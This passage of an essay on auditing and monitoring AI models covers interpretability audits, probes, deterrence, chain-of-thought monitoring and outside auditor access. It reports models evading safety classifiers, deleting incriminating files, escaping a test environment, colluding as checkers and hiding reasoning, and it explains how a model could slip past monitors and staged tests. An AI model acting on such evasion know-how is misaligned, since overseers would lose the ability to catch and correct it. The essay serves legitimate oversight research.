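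Their own 2026 experiment separated the two kinds of access. The agents could always converse with the model, and the researchers varied their other tools. Without training data, an NLA raised the success rate from under 3% to 12–15%. An NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, who mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. Agents did better still when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the fabricated documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave no further improvement.

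The NLA helped the agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. They could find habits such as putting chocolate in a recipe by talking to the model.

A success rate of 12% may be more useful than it sounds, because a developer can run many audits. If each audit has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 72%, compared with at most 26% if each has a chance below 3%. But someone would still have to recognise the right report among several wrong ones, whereas the experiment used a grading model that had been given the answer.

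### Are planted aims too easy to find?

Training a model to have a known fault may leave traces that natural faults don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to find them. The researchers studied 33 models fine-tuned on something specific, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They had trained the 20 false-fact models themselves and took the other 13 from earlier studies. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. In the middle layer, they calculated

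δ = (average activation in the fine-tuned model) − (average activation in the original)

separately for each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning affected only the relevant subject, this difference should contain little information about it, because the text had nothing to do with that subject.

The activation difference often revealed the subject clearly. The researchers translated it into the words it most resembled, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. A person reading those numbers would find no mention of cats, but the activation difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

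An agent based on GPT-5 then used the results to try to work out what each model had learned. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only converse with the models at identifying the general subject, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss slightly by leaning towards baking whatever the input. Removing the constant difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended lesson less well.

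An auditing tool that succeeds on such models may therefore be detecting traces of how researchers planted the fault. A fault that arises during ordinary training, from a few examples among millions on other subjects, might leave no comparable trace. The method also needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared. It's unclear how far the concern about traces applies to Anthropic's auditing game, where the fabricated documents were part of a larger body of text. But success rates on planted faults are more likely to overstate than understate how well the tools would work on natural ones.

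### Cheap monitors for deployed systems

A monitor for deployed models can be useful by picking out the cases that deserve a closer look, even if it explains nothing. Google's probes for Gemini are the clearest example. The best of the probes described earlier cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify each request.

It matters that probes take little compute to run, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Suppose that 100 of every million outputs contain such an attempt, and that a probe catches 57% of them and flags 2% of the other outputs, roughly the error rates of the *AgentDecept* probe for falsified work. In a million outputs, it would catch 57 attempts and raise about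 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

A company could not have people investigate 20,000 false alarms for every 57 real ones, but a language model could read the flagged outputs and pass on the few that looked serious. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the two stages together would cost about 2% as much as having the language model read everything. They would still miss at least 43 of the 100 attempts. This could be acceptable for a fault that recurs, because the company would soon catch an example and could investigate, but much less so if a single attempt could do irreversible harm.

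Compute requirements also limit the use of more informative tools. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so they are better suited to examining a few transcripts that a less compute-intensive method has already picked out.

### How much does a second kind of test add?

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 30% of faults and internal tests miss 40%. If the errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of all faults. But the internal tests might miss every fault that the behavioural tests miss, in which case they would catch nothing new and 30% of faults would still go undetected.

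| Share of behavioural misses that internal tests also miss | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 40% (independent errors) | 12% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 100% | 30% |

If 10% of models are faulty and neither test raises false alarms, a model that passes the behavioural tests has a 3.2% chance of being faulty. Passing the internal tests as well lowers this to 1.3% if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 3.2% if they coincide. The developer sees two clean results in both cases. Improving the internal tests so that they miss 30% of faults instead of 40% would reduce the combined misses from 12% to 9% if the errors were independent, but would make no difference if they still coincided. Measuring how often both tests miss the same faults is therefore at least as important as measuring their separate error rates.

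Developers could estimate the overlap by planting faults, setting aside those that the behavioural tests miss and checking how many of these the internal tests catch. A precise estimate would need many planted faults. With 100, the behavioural tests would miss about 30. If the internal tests missed 12 of those, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, so both tests together might miss between 7% and 17% of all faults. The result would also apply only to planted faults, which may be unusually easy to find by internal methods.

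Internal and behavioural evidence appear to be at least partly complementary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared what Opus 4.6 said about being tested with what the NLA indicated on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the model's words revealed awareness more often than the NLA did. Each method therefore found cases the other missed, although nobody knows how many both missed.

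There are also reasons to expect different checks to miss the same faults. If a fault appears only in real use, an internal tool run on transcripts from artificial tests may have nothing to detect. A probe can also rely on the same clues in the text as a behavioural monitor. And one AI developer's models may do much of the work at every stage. In the NLA audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 using a verbaliser that had started as a copy of that version, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's safety assessments more generally, since models from one family may agree because they share assumptions. A company could reduce this risk by using outside auditors and other developers' models.

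### A second attempt, deterrence and a reason to pause

Olah's strongest argument for auditing is that it gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. If they find before release that a model has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. They need only a test that finds the problem, not a complete explanation of the model, and they can look for problems throughout training.

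As the previous section explained, this works only if developers don't train the model to pass the test, and each new attempt can be expensive. A partial explanation can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to questions in English, the NLA led researchers to faulty training examples, so they knew what to change. A detector that only flagged the problem would have left them to guess. According to the account of Olah's views, the argument applies only to AI systems that aren't actively trying to deceive the tools, and he hoped that adversarial auditing games would help make those tools more reliable.

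Deterrence, an argument associated with Karnofsky, applies to systems that do behave strategically. Internal tests can make such a system less likely to misbehave by raising the chance that it would be caught. Let G be what the system gains if it gets away with something, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught. The system does better by behaving well if

p > G / (G + L)

If a system would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping detection, it is deterred only when the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. A behavioural test with a 10% chance of catching it would not be enough. Adding an independent internal test with a 12% chance would raise the total to 1 − 0.9 × 0.88 = 20.8%, which is just enough to deter the system even though the internal test would usually fail to catch it.

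But if the gain is nine times the loss, as it might be for a system that could permanently escape human control, the threshold is 90%. Deterrence also requires the system to care about what would happen to it and to estimate the risk fairly accurately. It may know that the tools fail most of the time, or which kinds of reasoning they miss. And deterrence wouldn't prevent failures that involve no calculation, such as a model misunderstanding its instructions.

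Internal evidence could also give a company or a government a reason to pause or to delay a release. A single bad action is easy to dismiss as a mistake, but evidence that the model knew it was breaking a rule is more worrying. However, outsiders can't easily check a claim about activations, especially one from a tool that sometimes produces false details. Redwood Research has argued that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to convince people. Steering partly meets this objection because it can turn an internal finding into behaviour. Anyone can read the transcript in which a steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, though a sceptic could say that the steering caused the misbehaviour.

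So far, Anthropic has published worrying findings of this kind alongside models it then released. Its finding about deception in Opus 4.7 was among the concerns that got the most attention inside the company, but it still released the model. That may have been reasonable, since awareness is only one part of the evidence about a model, but it leaves the argument about pausing largely untested.

### The danger of false reassurance

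A weak internal test can do harm if people trust it too much. In the example above, a model that passed both tests had a 3.2% chance of being faulty if the tests' errors coincided, but a company that assumed the errors were independent would put the chance at 1.3%. Suppose the company had planned to monitor the model closely after release, and that this would prevent three-quarters of the harm from a fault. The remaining risk would be equivalent to a 0.8% chance of an unmonitored fault. If the second clean result persuaded the company to drop the monitoring, the risk would be 3.2%, four times what it would have been without the internal test.

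Anthropic has warned against this kind of mistake in its own reports. When its researchers compared the early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5, they found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. They described the experiments as "far from airtight" and said the result did not rule out strategic deception. Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and that part could include a feature related to deception.

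METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also thought that Anthropic might have missed behaviours similar to those it had found, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

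## What does oversight lose if only behaviour can be checked?

Overseers who see only behaviour can't reliably distinguish a model that shares their aims from one that behaves well because it expects to be caught. Suppose one model follows the rule "do what the user wants", and another follows "do what the user wants, unless I could get away with something else". Whenever the second model thinks it would be caught, the two give identical outputs. We can learn which model we have only from a test on which the two would behave differently. If we start with a 10% chance that we have the second model, a million answers that both models would give should leave that chance at 10%.

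The two models must differ on some inputs. As a commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) pointed out, a model that gave safe outputs on every possible input would be safe, whatever its reasons. The trouble comes from inputs that nobody has tried. The two XOR networks in the first section agreed on all four training inputs and differed on (0.5, 0.5), which anyone could have tested. For a very capable model, the untested input may be a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers have to predict what the model will do on dangerous inputs from what it does on safe ones, because they may not get another chance if it fails on a dangerous one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*.

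Internal evidence could in principle distinguish the two models on ordinary inputs, because the second model has to work out whether it would be caught, and that calculation probably leaves a trace in its activations. No existing tool can reliably find such a trace, but looking for one requires internal access.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

Tests have a statistical limit even for a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. If a model fails at random on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 0.03%.

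| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A limit of 30,000 failures may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for sabotage. The limit also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. A model that misbehaves only after some future event could pass any number of tests today. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

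A deceptive model could escape detection in tests without being able to recognise them. Suppose it misbehaves at one apparent opportunity in 10,000, chosen at random. A developer who stages 1,000 fake opportunities has about a 10% chance of catching it. If copies of the model then meet a million real opportunities, they will misbehave at about 100 of them. This strategy needs many real opportunities, and the first attempt that someone notices could expose it. But convincing fakes can take a lot of work to build, so a developer may have far fewer than 1,000.

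### Rewards, adversarial training and audits

Karnofsky thought that other safety measures would suffer without progress on reading a network's internals. Rewarding good behaviour is one example, because the rewards are only as accurate as the supervisor who gives them. Suppose honest work on a hard programming task earns 0.6 on average, while a hidden shortcut earns 1 if the supervisor misses it and 0 if not. Training favours the shortcut unless the supervisor catches at least 40% of shortcuts. Karnofsky suggested especially large penalties for misbehaviour that is hard to detect. If a shortcut that gets caught earns −3 instead of 0, the supervisor needs to catch only 10%. But no penalty works on a shortcut that the supervisor never catches. Signals from inside the network might reveal some of these shortcuts, though using those signals in the reward risks making them unreliable.

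In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. If they see only outputs, they have to search by trying prompts. A trigger made of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²³ sequences. With access to gradients, a program can estimate which changes to a prompt would make the bad behaviour more likely. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such searches on open models and reusing the results. Amodei similarly argues that developers who can't look inside a model can only discover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards, one at a time, and that looking inside might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

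Researchers with internal access can also change the activations directly, which might make a model act as if it had a real opportunity to misbehave, without anyone writing a scenario that would fool it. Searching for bad behaviour this way can still miss things, and gradients would help little in finding a trigger that works like a well-designed password check.

Adversarial training also leaves developers unsure whether the model has lost the bad tendency or become better at recognising staged scenarios, since its answers in later tests could look the same either way. Measuring and suppressing evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is one of the few ways to investigate which has happened.

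Audits would suffer less, because much of auditing is examining what a model produced. Karnofsky proposed choosing some of an AI's work at random and spending 100 times the usual effort on checking it. This should help to find a flaw in a program, but it may not show whether the model put the flaw there deliberately. A deliberate flaw suggests that there may be others. Auditors can get this wrong in both directions. They might have taken Mythos Preview's mislabelled macro for carelessness. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself but turned out to be very confused.

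### AI systems that check one another

As AI systems do more work that people can't easily evaluate, developers may need other AI systems to check it. Karnofsky thought a checker similar to the system it supervises might notice the same opportunities for deception, including ones that people would miss. But if one AI accuses another of deception, people still have to decide which of them to believe.

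He wrote that without access to internals, the AIs would have to argue about each other "based purely on behavior and incentives". Some disputes would still be easy to settle. If the checker claims that a certain input makes a program delete its logs, anyone can run the program on that input. A claim that a research plan is subtly designed to fail is much harder to judge, and people might side with whichever AI argues better.

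Much depends on the judge. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work and sabotages 10 of them. A second AI, acting as judge, flags 9 of those 10, along with 50 sound ones.

| Judge's accuracy | Real sabotage upheld | False alarms upheld | Share of upheld flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.4 | 20 | 21% |
| 95% | 8.6 | 2.5 | 77% |

The checker is the same in both rows. A reliable way to read either AI's internal state would improve the judge's accuracy. Today's tools might not improve it much, because they miss many cases and sometimes invent details.

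The AIs might also collude. Karnofsky imagined one AI giving up reward to keep people deceived, expecting more powerful AIs to compensate it later. Colluding checkers that hide a problem give the same report as honest checkers that find none. Developers can make collusion harder without reading activations, by using checkers with different training, abilities and incentives. Karnofsky also saw some value in disputes that people can't resolve, because a large number of them would be good evidence of a serious problem.

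### What outside auditors can see

Governments and customers often depend on outside auditors, who usually see less than the developer does. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls in between. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

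"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's inputs and outputs. With only those, an auditor can't test the parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and only the model's own refusal would still protect people if someone stole the weights. Even that protection might be weak, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

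Their main example is a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for cases of this, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, though this would not be proof, since classifiers can miss information.

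*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box tests show how a system behaves, work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues think that developers can manage the risk of leaks from deeper access, for instance by letting auditors work on site or run approved tools without copying the weights. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

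In 2026, auditors still had little access to models' internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion.

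The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the code's terms. They equate black-box access with "best practice", grey-box access with "the state of the art" and white-box access with "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a company could meet one of the code's standards without showing an evaluator any of the model's internals.

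Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access matters. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how many of a model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had. The results depended on the task:

- **Measuring unequal treatment.** The auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals did.
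- **Detecting substituted answers.** A dishonest developer sometimes passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. Access was decisive here, and the early layers helped most, presumably because they stay closest to the original input.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a first hidden layer was crucial, while access to more layers was not. On kinds of lie that were missing from the auditor's training, more access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did.

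Internal access was therefore most useful when someone might be manipulating the outputs, which fits the argument about identical behaviour. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. A better auditor might also do more with the same access.

Outside investigators may not get full access even to behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

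### Reading a model's written reasoning

The chain of thought falls between behaviour and internal state. People can read it without special tools, and it can show how the model reached an answer. Carlsmith compares this to inspecting a company, which is easier than inspecting a human brain because employees write down their plans. The comparison holds only if the documents reflect what drives the company's decisions.

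One reason to expect the text to be informative on hard tasks is that a model has a fixed number of layers for processing each token, so a calculation with too many successive steps has to pass through the text. Nanda expects models to need the chain of thought for intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of their ability. But a simple decision to mislead someone may need no written steps, as Mythos Preview's macro suggests. Still, the text can reveal more than an internal tool does, as it did in the blackmail test of Opus 4.6.

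Overseers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. If they rewrite it to support a different conclusion and the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning can disrupt any message hidden in its exact wording. Nanda also suggests editing the reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested, then seeing what it does. This resembles the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 but needs no access to activations.

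These methods work only as long as models reason in readable text. Nanda said in the interview that models may know that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought. Training can also make the text less honest, whether developers intend it or not. Future models may also reason in vectors instead of words, which researchers call "neuralese". One commenter on Nanda's essay thought this reasonably likely for the models that most need watching. Another expected neuralese to be partly readable, but reading it would require the kind of internal tools that chain-of-thought monitoring is supposed to replace.

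Written reasoning may already be losing some of its value. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Carlsmith expects that keeping reasoning readable will eventually make AI systems slower or more expensive than their competitors. He thinks this disadvantage would be worth accepting at least some of the time, for example to get trustworthy help with safety research.

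### How far could a behavioural science go?

Carlsmith is more optimistic about studying behaviour than the argument about identical outputs might suggest. People learn whom to trust mostly from what others do, without reading their brains or running many controlled experiments on them. Researchers can test an AI on an enormous range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time and repeat the tests after each stage of training. AI systems can do much of this work. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after any change to get a summary of the model's behaviour on every input that is safe to test.

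The aim would be a theory that predicts behaviour in new situations. In one of his examples, developers train an AI not to press a button that gives it more computing power, even though pressing it would help the AI do its tasks. They want to know whether the AI will also avoid pressing the button when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can test this by leaving fans of several other teams out of training and then checking how the AI behaves with them. If it doesn't press the button with any of those fans, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

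This reasoning is sound if the new situation differs from the old ones in much the same way that they differ from one another. A real chance to seize power might differ from them in another way, and there may be no safe experiment that resembles it closely enough. The prediction also assumes that the AI isn't trying to mislead the researchers.

Carlsmith discusses several ways to study deception despite this problem. Researchers can examine its ingredients separately, such as awareness of being in training and goals that extend beyond the current task. They can deliberately train a model to deceive and see which tests expose it. They might also catch a model that is not yet able to hide its aims, or change a model's incentives so that it does better by revealing its aims.

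The most direct way to test whether a model would go rogue is to give it a fake opportunity that it believes is real. If this worked reliably, it would solve much of the problem, because developers could observe the behaviour they care about without the danger. But some fakes are much easier to recognise than to make. For example, a model that waits for a world with far more advanced technology will be hard to fool, because developers can't show it technology that doesn't exist. Carlsmith suggests that tools for editing a model's internal state might help by directly changing what it believes. He concludes that developers can't count on fake opportunities.

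He considers deliberate deception the hardest part of making an AI's motives safe, and doubts that behavioural methods alone can rule it out in a sufficiently advanced model. He still thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse a chance at world takeover. He acknowledges that this is a low standard, because what matters is whether the AI would actually refuse.

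### Would internal access solve the problem?

In his essay, Nanda argues against treating internal tools as the only reliable way to detect deception. He accepts that a capable model could fake good behaviour, but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would have to know they hadn't overlooked a part that produces deception, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. He doesn't expect either interpretability or behavioural checks to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a major breakthrough, and he recommends using both.

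He also thinks that creative behavioural methods could achieve a lot. One is to ask many copies of a model about the same events, without letting them communicate, and look for contradictions. If five copies each independently chose one of ten equally likely cover stories, the chance that they would all choose the same one is one in 10,000. But identical copies may tend to invent the same story, so agreement would be much weaker evidence of honesty than this figure suggests.

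Behaviour has revealed many of the known faults in models. Emergent misalignment, Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language and OLMo's compliance with harmful requests were all visible in the models' answers. In the last two cases, internal tools helped mainly to find the cause.

Behavioural checks that work on research models may not work on commercial ones. A commenter on Nanda's essay noted that asking a model about its hidden goals can work surprisingly well in experiments. The commenter suspected that this is partly because researchers put little effort into training those models to seem friendly, whereas companies work hard on a commercial chatbot's personality. The faults found from behaviour are also a biased sample, because they exclude any fault that hasn't yet affected what a model does.
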